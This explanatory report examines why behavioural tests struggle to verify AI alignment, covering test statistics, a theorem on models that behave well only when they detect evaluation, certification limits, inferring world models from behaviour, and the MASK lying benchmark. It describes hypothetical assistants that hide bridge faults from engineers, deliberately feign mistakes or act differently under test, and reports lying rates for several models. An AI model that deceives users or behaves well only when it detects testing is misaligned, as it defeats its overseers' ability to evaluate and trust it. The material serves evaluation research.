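Evaluators can learn more from each test by choosing one on which safe and unsafe models usually get different results. Suppose a team of attackers can provoke bad behaviour in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that raising the odds as much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers, if unsafe models misbehave on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If the attackers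 also succeed against 90% of safe models, a failed attempt is no evidence that the model is safe.

### When the tests differ from real use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the 3,000 test questions were all about steel bridges, but 2% of the questions engineers ask in practice are about timber ones. The clean record limits failures on steel bridges to about one in 1,000 but does not limit failures on timber ones. In a million uses, the assistant could be wrong about all 20,000 timber bridges and another 980 steel ones. More test questions about steel would reduce the 980 but not the 20,000.

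The tests must also be independent. An evaluator might produce 3,000 questions by writing 30 and asking each in 100 different wordings. If the wording makes no difference to the model, she has really run 30 tests, and the limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

She also has to recognise failures. If her inspectors notice only half of the assistant's errors, 3,000 apparently clean tests are still consistent with 2,000 failures in a million uses. More tests hardly help if nobody can tell whether an answer is right.

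### Models that behave alike in every test

Drawing the test questions at random from real ones would solve the timber problem, but it may not help if the model can tell it is being tested from signs such as a message from a test account or the absence of follow-up questions.

A theorem describes what an evaluator can't learn in this situation. A hypothesis θ is a complete account of how a model would behave. It assigns a probability π(a | h, z) to each action a, given the history h of earlier messages and actions and the signal z that the model detects. The signal can be anything the model can detect that is more or less common in tests than in use. A test regime is the finite set of histories that the tests can produce, together with the signals that accompany them.

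Under hypothesis θ, the assistant mentions cracks to everyone. Under a rival hypothesis θ′, it mentions them only when a question reads like an examination. If every test reads like an examination, the two hypotheses give the same probabilities throughout the tests. For any signal z, the probability of a whole transcript is

P(transcript | z) = ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z),

where oᵢ is the evaluator's i-th message, aᵢ is the model's reply, and hᵢ₋₁ is everything that came before. The evaluator's messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and so do the model's replies. Every possible transcript is therefore equally likely under θ and θ′. No way of scoring or analysing the transcripts can do better than guessing which hypothesis is true.

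Two models are indistinguishable if they behave identically in every test given, though they may differ elsewhere. When a model passes, the evaluator learns that it is one of the models that would have produced the same results. These include both the aligned assistant and the one that hides cracks from busy engineers.

The theorem holds only if the tests are finite, the model can act on the signal, and at least two of the hypotheses under consideration agree in the tests and disagree outside them. The last condition almost states the conclusion, but the theorem is still useful for ruling out remedies. Neither more tests of the same kind nor better statistics will separate the two assistants. An evaluator has to vary the signal, find a reason to exclude one of the hypotheses, or look inside the model.

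She can also try to remove the signal. Suppose tests and real questions are equally common, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, could correctly guess which is which 55% of the time. The model can't do better than that guesser, so its rate of any given failure can differ between tests and real use by at most 10 percentage points. If the guesser could do no better than a coin toss, the two rates would be equal. But a difference of 10 percentage points is too large to show that failures occur less than once in 1,000 uses. To keep the difference to a tenth of a percentage point, the guesser could be right no more than 50.05% of the time.

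The theorem assigns no probability to any hypothesis, so it doesn't imply that models which pass tests are probably misaligned. It doesn't imply that tests are useless either. It applies whether or not the model has a plan. An assistant might mention cracks only when answering formal questions because its training examples of formal questions happened to come from careful inspectors. In the tests, it would behave exactly like an assistant that was hiding something.

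Researchers have trained a small language model to follow one policy when told in its instructions that it is being evaluated and another when told that it is in real use, so models that meet the theorem's conditions can exist. Because they trained it to do this on purpose, their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models. Some experiments have measured how well current models detect tests.

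*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that equal behaviour now doesn't guarantee equal behaviour after an update either. It doesn't claim that standard training commonly produces models with this weakness.

### The trilemma

An evaluator might hope for a procedure that gives the right verdict on every model. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether one could exist and describes three properties that it should have:

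- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system
- completeness: it certifies every aligned system
- tractability: the time it takes grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system

Agarwal argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and quick if alignment requires good behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. Any two of these properties are fairly easy to combine. A procedure that always answers "aligned" is complete and quick but unsound, while one that always answers "misaligned" is sound and quick but incomplete. For some networks, exact solvers can check a precisely stated requirement soundly and completely, but they may take exponential time.

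For a common kind of neural network, checking whether the outputs meet even a simple requirement is NP-complete. This means that no known method is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is just as hard for someone who can read all of the network's weights.

The other argument, about information, is the one that bears on outside evidence. Agarwal illustrates it with a simple family of systems, which we can think of as assistants that decide whether to close a bridge. Each bridge has a risk score x between 0 and 1, and an assistant with cut-off θ closes the bridge if x is greater than θ. An assistant counts as aligned if it closes bridges over at least 95% of the score range, so θ must be 0.05 or less.

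An assistant with a cut-off of 0.04 is aligned, and one with a cut-off of 0.06 is not. They make the same decision about every bridge except those with scores between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier who asks only about scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get identical answers from both, so she must give both the same verdict. She is unsound if she certifies them and incomplete if she rejects them.

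The verifier could instead have asked about a bridge with a score of 0.05, which the assistant with the lower cut-off closes and the other leaves open. This question gives the right verdict on almost every assistant in the family. If an assistant closes the bridge, its cut-off is below 0.05, so she is right to certify it. Leaving the bridge open means a cut-off of 0.05 or more, so she is wrong to reject the assistant only if its cut-off is exactly 0.05. The example therefore works only if the verifier doesn't know which score to ask about.

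Agarwal's more general bound also assumes that the verifier doesn't know the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems when it chooses its questions. A verifier's n questions divide the range of scores into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Agarwal places the boundary in the middle of that gap. A sound verifier then has to reject every system whose cut-off lies in the gap, including those in the aligned half, which has a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). With nine questions, that is at least 5% of all possible cut-offs. But this argument requires choosing the boundary after seeing the questions, and a county that has already decided what it wants can put a question at the boundary.

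Language models are harder to test by questioning, even when the standard is clear. The county doesn't want an unsafe bridge called safe, but it doesn't know which of the countless possible conversations would make the assistant call one safe. In the simple family, behaviour changes at only one point, and the verifier knows from the standard where that point must not be. But a large network's behaviour can change in a vast number of places.

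For these larger systems, Agarwal assumes that for every finite set of questions, there are two systems that answer all of them identically but have different alignment scores. The argument for this is that if finite tests could settle whether a system was aligned, alignment would mean no more than passing tests. That doesn't follow. In the simple family, we can learn from one well-chosen question how an assistant will treat infinitely many other bridges, because we know what kind of system we are questioning.

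Given the assumption, the rest of the proof is short. The verifier sees identical answers from both systems, so it gives them the same verdict, which the proof concludes is wrong for one of them. That follows only if the systems fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, but the assumption is only that their scores differ. For example, after the question about 0.05, assistants with cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.02 are still indistinguishable and have different scores, 0.99 and 0.98, but both are aligned. Strengthening the assumption enough to make the proof work would mean assuming most of the conclusion.

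The trilemma is therefore best read as a warning against certificates that claim to cover everything, since certificates for a limited range of inputs remain possible. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and used its weights to calculate guaranteed limits on its output. This method certified regions covering up to 49% of the intended safe range, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. Its guarantee weakens quickly as the region grows, though a slower, more exact solver might have reached a result for the larger regions in such a small network. Someone who sees only the network's outputs could not use either method.

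### Rice's theorem

Writers on AI safety often support claims like the trilemma with a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, we can build an assistant that first runs the program to the end and then answers every question about bridges well. This assistant is good if the program stops, but never answers anybody if the program runs forever. An algorithm that could always identify good assistants would therefore also decide which programs stop, which is impossible.

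Alignment looks like a property of this kind, but as Agarwal acknowledges, Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models that have a fixed limit on input length and compute with numbers of limited precision. These models have finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a verifier could try all of them. In practice there are far too many. A model that reads up to 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. For models with these limits, Agarwal relies on the result about NP-completeness instead.

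Rice's theorem also rules out only a method that works for all programs, and doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular one. For example, it's easy to prove that an assistant which always answers "I don't know" will never call an unsafe bridge safe. A developer who builds a system with a proof in mind may be able to complete that proof, even though someone given an arbitrary system would fail.

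The theorem gives no reason to prefer evidence from inside the model either, because it applies even when the verifier has the program's complete code. An outside evaluator has the further problem of seeing only some of the program's outputs.

### When a few questions are enough

If an evaluator knows enough about how a system makes decisions, a short test can establish how it will behave in untested cases. The paper *Value Alignment Verification* aims to construct a minimal set of questions for checking whether a robot's behaviour meets human expectations. According to Panigrahi and Patnaik, in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, who reproduced the work, the original paper tests the idea in gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares) and in a driving simulation. Under suitable conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

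The central assumption is that the robot is rational, in the sense that it always chooses the action that is best according to its own aims. In the simplest case, those aims are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator already knows. If w is the list of weights and φ(A) is the list of features of option A, the robot prefers A to B when

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0.

The evaluator therefore learns something about the weights from each choice. She only needs to ask enough questions to narrow the possible weights to a region where the robot would make every choice people want.

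Suppose an assistant decides whether to close a bridge by considering only the risk of collapse and the hours of delay that closure would cause. It closes the bridge when k times the risk is greater than the delay, where k is a number the county doesn't know. The county would accept any k between 90,000 and 110,000 hours. The county first asks about a bridge with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse, where closure would cause 90 hours of delay. If the assistant closes it, k must be greater than 90,000. The county then asks about the same risk with 110 hours of delay. If the assistant leaves that bridge open, k is at most 110,000. These two answers prove that the assistant will make acceptable decisions about every combination of risk and delay, including the infinitely many that the county hasn't asked about.

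This is possible because the assumptions exclude nearly all the alternatives. If the assistant secretly cares about a third feature, such as whether the mayor uses the bridge, the two questions may not reveal it. If it uses one value of k when it detects a test and another when it doesn't, the county learns only the first value. Panigrahi and Patnaik relaxed one of the simplifying assumptions by examining a robot whose reward depends non-linearly on the features. There is no agreed list of features for a language model that people can ask about anything.

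The test has one advantage over methods that try to infer a system's exact aims from its choices. Different aims can lead to the same choices, so those methods may have no unique answer. The county doesn't need a unique answer, because any k in the acceptable range will do.

### The argument from induction

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from the limits of testing. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, he claims that safety testing "can at best provide an illusion" that alignment has been solved. He points out that a language model can encounter an unlimited number of situations and that any test covers only a few. In his example, a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Everything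 the model did before that date would fit both rules equally well.

That date has passed, but we can repeat the argument with any later one. It resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We can't tell from this evidence alone whether to expect emeralds first examined after the date to be green or blue.

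Arvan's argument therefore applies to everything we learn from experience. The fact that a bridge has stood for eighty years is consistent with the hypothesis that it will fall down next week. Arvan recommends that we deter AI systems from misbehaving as we deter people, through police, military and social practices. But our confidence in deterrence comes from how people have behaved so far, which also fits any number of hypotheses about how they will behave next year. If finite evidence could give us only an illusion of knowledge, his own proposal would have no better support than the tests he rejects.

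Kaur gives a more practical reply, using the example of drug trials. Drugs such as thalidomide had seemed safe in small trials but then caused harm. Medicine still relied on trials after that, but they had to be large enough to support the particular claims people wanted to make.

A defender of Arvan could answer that we have good reasons to dismiss the strange hypotheses about bridges and aspirin. We understand how steel fails, and the day of the week doesn't affect it. But a language model's behaviour can depend on a date in its input and may depend on signs that it is being tested, and its training may have rewarded it for appearing well behaved. We don't yet have a theory of language models that would let us exclude such conditional rules as confidently as engineers exclude them for bridges.

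This is a good reason to take the conditional rule more seriously for a model than for a bridge, but the tests still provide evidence. Suppose an evaluator is initially 90% confident that an assistant will never fail. She assigns a 9% probability to its failing once in every 1,000 questions, whether or not anyone is testing it, and 1% to its behaving well only in tests. After 3,000 clean tests, she should be 98.4% confident that it will never fail. The probability that it fails at the same rate everywhere drops to 0.5%, while the probability that it behaves well only in tests rises slightly, to 1.1%. The tests have removed most of her doubt, but more tests of the same kind cannot reduce that 1.1%.

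## Recovering a model's picture of the world from what it does

In the previous section, the county learned how its assistant weighs risk against delay by asking two questions. This worked because the assistant and the county agreed about the risk. Suppose instead a bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse, but the assistant believes the chance is 1 in 500. If it closes the bridge, causing 90 hours of delay, the county will conclude that k is greater than 90,000. The choice shows only that k is greater than 45,000, so the assistant may care about safety half as much as the county thinks.

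What a system does depends on both its aims and its picture of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, draw this as a triangle of a world model, a goal and a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Any two of them can help to fix the other:

- a world model and a goal give a policy, by planning
- a policy and a world model give a goal, by a method called inverse reinforcement learning
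- a policy and a goal give a world model, which is what Richens and colleagues prove

Someone who sees only behaviour knows one corner of the triangle and has to assume something about another.

### When only behaviour is known

Suppose the north bridge has a 90% chance of collapsing this year and the south bridge a 10% chance, and an assistant sends every lorry over the north bridge. It may want the lorries to arrive but have the two figures the wrong way round. Or it may have the right figures and want the lorries in the river. Give each assistant a score of 1 when it gets what it wants and −1 when it doesn't:

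| | Believed chance that the north bridge collapses | Wants the bridge to | Expected score, north | Expected score, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken assistant | 10% | hold | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Malicious assistant | 90% | collapse | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The scores match for any other bridge too, provided that the mistaken assistant always assigns probability q where the malicious one assigns 1 − q. Both then expect a score of 1 − 2q, so they make the same choice between any two bridges. Testing them on more bridges therefore won't show which one has made an honest factual error and which is misaligned. Asking them whether the north bridge is safe may not help either, since the mistaken assistant says yes because it believes so and the malicious one says yes to keep the lorries coming.

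The county could show the assistant an inspection report and see whether it changes the route. This test is better, but it depends on assumptions about how the assistant learns from evidence and about whether it would change the route just to avoid suspicion.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They write about inferring what people want, but the mathematics applies equally to machines. They represent an agent's aims by a reward function R, and everything that leads from its aims to its actions by a planner p. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes, so a false belief about a bridge belongs there. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy π has to find a planner and a reward function that satisfy

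p(R) = π.

For every possible reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer can predict everything it will do. An observer who picks one of these reward functions and acts on it can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

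An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They then define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If "wants the lorries to arrive and plans well" explains the assistant's behaviour, so does "wants them to crash and always picks the action that is worst for its own aim". The second description needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as short. Some useless explanations are among the shortest, such as that the agent wants nothing and just happens to act as it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture that a realistic account of a person, with all of that person's biases, is longer. All of these comparisons depend on the programming language,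 since anyone can design a language in which their favourite explanation is short.

To choose between such explanations, an observer needs normative assumptions about which aims are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly make these assumptions about each other and often agree on the result. Smolin and Wilder made one when they required β to be positive in their formula linking a model's degree of belief z to its decisions. If we replace every z with 1 − z and reverse the sign of β, the formula fits the same decisions equally well but gives the model the opposite beliefs.

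We can reasonably dismiss an agent that always defeats its own aims, since it would be a strange product of evolution or training. The malicious assistant is harder to dismiss, because it plans well, its beliefs are true, and its choices between bridges give no reason to rule it out.

### When the goal is known

An experimenter who can give an agent goals, and knows that it pursues them competently, can do much better. Richens and colleagues consider a world with finitely many states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

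A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal and chooses each action based on that goal and what has happened so far. The goal may be to reach a state immediately or eventually, to reach several states in order, or to complete any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

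The failure rate δ measures the agent against the best possible one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have any particular design or training.

The experimenter finds the probabilities by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot presses a button that raises the barrier on a bridge with probability P, which we want to know. The experimenter gives it the goal of either switching on a red lamp and then having the barrier rise at most k times in ten presses, or switching on a green lamp and then having it rise more than k times. The robot can influence the barrier only by pressing the button, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative,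 and the lamp shows which one it chose.

If P is 0.7, the barrier has a 35% chance of rising at most six times in ten presses, and a 62% chance of rising at most seven times. A perfect robot therefore switches on the green lamp for every k up to 6 and the red lamp from 7 onwards. An experimenter who sees the lamp change at k = 7 estimates P as 7/10, although the robot never stated a probability.

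A less capable robot may choose the wrong alternative when the two are almost equally likely. With δ = 0.1, it still has to change lamps at 7 in this example. With δ = 0.6, it could change anywhere from 6 to 8, so the experimenter's estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each press adds two steps to the goal and the lamp adds one, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21 and 100 presses make one of depth 201. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimate of P is at most about 0.17 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Even if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201, its choices determine P to within 0.16.

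The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Suppose pressing the button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dropping the barrier on a car. At depth 201 with δ = 0.1, the error can reach 0.0033, more than three times that probability. The robot might treat the accident as impossible and still meet the required standard, so general competence is poor evidence that an agent understands rare disasters.

The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. A myopic agent cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can use its choices to put any bounds on the probabilities. To choose between the red button and the green one for raising the barrier, such an agent needs to know only which is more likely to work. It would choose red if the red button worked 90% of the time and the green one 80%, and also if the figures were 20% and 10%.

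### Testing and extending the result

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then gave them simpler goals that compare runs of successes with runs of failures. With goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the method still worked because they did well on average.

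These agents had each learned an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test whether agents built without a world model acquire one anyway. For that claim we have to rely on the theorem, which shows only that a competent agent's policy contains the information. Its authors say it doesn't establish that the agent uses the information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

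The method is meant to recover the true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. If a robot has a badly wrong picture of the barrier, it will fail at many goals and the theorem won't apply to it. Richens and colleagues suggest measuring success by the agent's own model of the world instead. The same queries then recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. If a robot changes lamps at 3, it is acting as if the barrier rises 30% of the time, so an experimenter who knows the true figure is 70% has found a false belief.

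This reading still assumes that the robot is trying to do what it was told, which the method can't establish. The experimenter could detect a crude saboteur when k is 10, because it would choose "more than ten times in ten presses", and no belief about the barrier could make that a sensible choice. But a robot that wanted to seem mistaken could change lamps at 3 on purpose, and the experimenter would then credit it with a false belief that it doesn't have.

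*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two lamps by tossing a coin does at least half as well as the best agent, yet we can't learn anything about its picture of the world from its choices. The bound on the error is also looser. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.36 for ten presses and 0.08 for 100, compared with 0.17 and 0.05 for agents that don't randomise.

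Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose an optimal robot prefers attempting three successes in a row to attempting a single failure, but prefers attempting a single failure to attempting four successes in a row. Then the probability of success, P, satisfies P³ ≥ 1 − P ≥ P⁴, so P is between 0.68 and 0.72. With two-alternative goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

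The same paper extends the result to worlds that the agent can only partly observe. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof refer to the real states and have no deadline. An agent can wander at random until it reaches the button, and may achieve its goal without noticing. Its only real decision is which lamp to switch on at the start, and for that it needs to know P. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if agents are penalised for being slow. Real assistants usually have deadlines and have to recognise when they have finished, so this extension applies to them less than its title suggests.

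### Models that predict sequences

A model can predict text well even if it has a poor picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Any column with space left is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

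Their own tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about such systems, implies that for any two different states (in the most compact description of the system), some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long, which is why checking one move at a time can miss a serious fault. The researchers test two things:

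- compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both
- distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that separate them after one sequence and not the other

The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real. The compression test has only a precision score, because there are no true differences to find. That score is 1 if the model draws no false differences.

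Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models they had trained on Manhattan routes based on records of taxi rides. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and some from random walks through the city.

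By ordinary standards the models did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Inside evidence looked good too, since a probe could read the current intersection from the models' activations in more than 90% of cases. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
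|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the model trained on random walks. The resulting map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check that a few errors hadn't caused this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the true one.

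An inaccurate map might not matter if a model always finds the shortest route, so the researchers introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the share of routes that were possible fell from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. When they replaced half of the turns, it fell to zero. The model trained on random walks still produced a possible route 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Its compression score was only 0.50, so a model can fail the strict compression test and still have a picture of the city good enough for getting around.

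The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. When two openings led to the same board, a model trained on championship games usually failed to treat them alike, while one trained on artificial games did well on both tests. Championship games and shortest routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow. A model trained on them can predict well by learning which moves good players make or which routes good drivers take, but it then has little information to guide it outside those games and routes.

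These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents that succeed at a wide range of goals. The systems here are capable despite their incoherent world models, but a navigator that gets lost after a detour is not such an agent. Together, the theorem and these results suggest that an outsider can learn more about a system's world model by giving it varied and unusual tasks than by confirming that it does its usual one well.

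Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved every puzzle that gave enough information to fix the arrangement. But its compression score was 0.21, which means that when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements open, it often allowed different statements to follow them. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These scores are evidence that a model can solve such puzzles without reliably tracking which arrangements are still possible. They are weaker evidence of how today's models would do, because all eight are much less capable than current models.

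### How a model learns something new

Another way to find out how a model represents the world is to train it on a new task and see how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe. They take a model already trained to predict sequences, train it further on a small set of examples, and look at its answers in other cases. The examples follow a rule that depends only on the true state of the world. If the model represents this state, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state and, across many such rules, usually give different answers for different states.

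Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new systems almost exactly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But the model did poorly on the probe for the state under Newton's laws, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often generalised in the same way for very different orbits and in different ways for very similar ones.

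The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law of gravitation makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions, and ran it on five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none made physical sense. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers gave another model the true state and repeated the exercise, the search recovered Newton's law from every sample.

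The strange formulas may not be laws that the model follows. The search always returns a formula, even a badly fitting one if the predictions follow no simple rule. The test may also have been harder than it looks. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a record of positions contains little information about that mass, although the force depends on it. The comparison model had been given the masses. The lack of information about mass can't explain the whole failure, because the positions do reveal distance, and three of the five formulas left distance out.

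Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' orbits very well before Newton explained them, so a model that forecasts very well may have learned something like Kepler's rules but not Newton's. The orbit model has not learned what it would need to answer a new kind of question about the same planets.

The researchers found weaker versions of this failure in simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves left or right along a line of up to five positions. Every model they trained made only legal moves on the longest line. But on the probe, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the line grew longer.

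In Othello, about 90% of the moves the models ranked highest were legal, but training gave the models little tendency to rely on the state of the board. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while an untrained one scored 0.71. Training also reduced its score for telling different boards apart, from 0.84 to 0.62. When asked to reconstruct the board, trained models often produced an incorrect board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next, which was all their training required.

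The probe has some practical use, because models that did better on it also did better when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended on the board, such as identifying which player had more pieces.

### What the experimenter has to know

These designs depend on knowing the true world. Vafa and colleagues could score the navigators because they had the street map, and the orbit model because they had written the simulation. The lamp queries are a partial exception, since the experimenter can put them to an agent without knowing any probabilities. But without them she can't check the agent's failure rate, which compares its performance with the best possible in the true world, and so she can't say how accurate her estimates are.

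Most of the designs also use small models trained for the purpose. An experimenter can query every transition in a world of 20 states, but nobody could list every possible state of a county's bridges, let alone of everything people discuss with an assistant. The inductive bias probe uses only the model's answers, but the researchers had to train each model further to get them, which Casper and colleagues count as white-box access. In principle, an evaluator could put the training examples in a language model's prompt instead.

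The seating puzzles suggest a way to apply such tests to large models. An evaluator can describe a small world in the prompt and make up its rules, so that she knows every possible state even though she knows little about the model. For the bridge assistant, she might invent a county with four bridges, describe the same closures in different orders, and check whether the assistant allows the same routes each time. If the routes differ, she has found a fault in how it keeps track of closures. Even if they match, she still has to find out whether its picture of the real county is right.

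## Tests against answers that are known or become known

The evaluator has to compare the assistant's answers with the facts to find out whether it is right about the real county. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and report the share of questions a model gets right. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers. In mathematics, researchers often use another language model to check whether the model's answer is equivalent to the one in the key. In programming, the benchmark runs the model's code through a set of tests.

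The resulting score measures truthfulness on those questions but doesn't explain the wrong answers. If the assistant calls a weak bridge safe, it may be honestly mistaken, lying, or guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

### Separating lies from errors

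Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to separate lies from errors. They published 1,000 of its 1,500 examples and held back the rest to detect models that fit the public ones too closely. Each example concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%), and includes a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, including private instructions to give the user a false account, requests for made-up statistics, and unfinished drafts that already contain falsehoods.

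The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its answer without pressure, and its belief is inaccurate if its answer without pressure differs from the true answer. If the model evades the question under pressure, or its answers without pressure disagree with one another, the example doesn't count as a lie.

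Suppose a contractor tells the assistant to reassure callers, and the assistant tells a caller that a bridge is safe. If the assistant consistently says the bridge is weak when asked neutrally, MASK would count its statement to the caller as a lie, whether or not the bridge is safe.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed lying rates for ten of them. Of those ten, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Each of the leading models they show was openly honest in at most 46% of examples, because many replies were evasive. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models lie.

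The researchers also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to be much more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match exactly and −1 if one reverses the other.) A developer therefore can't cite a rising score on a factual benchmark as evidence that its models have become more honest.

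Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. A model with no consistent beliefs can't lie by this definition, so it would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. Comparing models only on examples where each has a consistent belief would be fairer.

Two checks suggest that the benchmark mostly detects what it is meant to. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, in a follow-up designed to remove the pressure. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where that verdict was clear.

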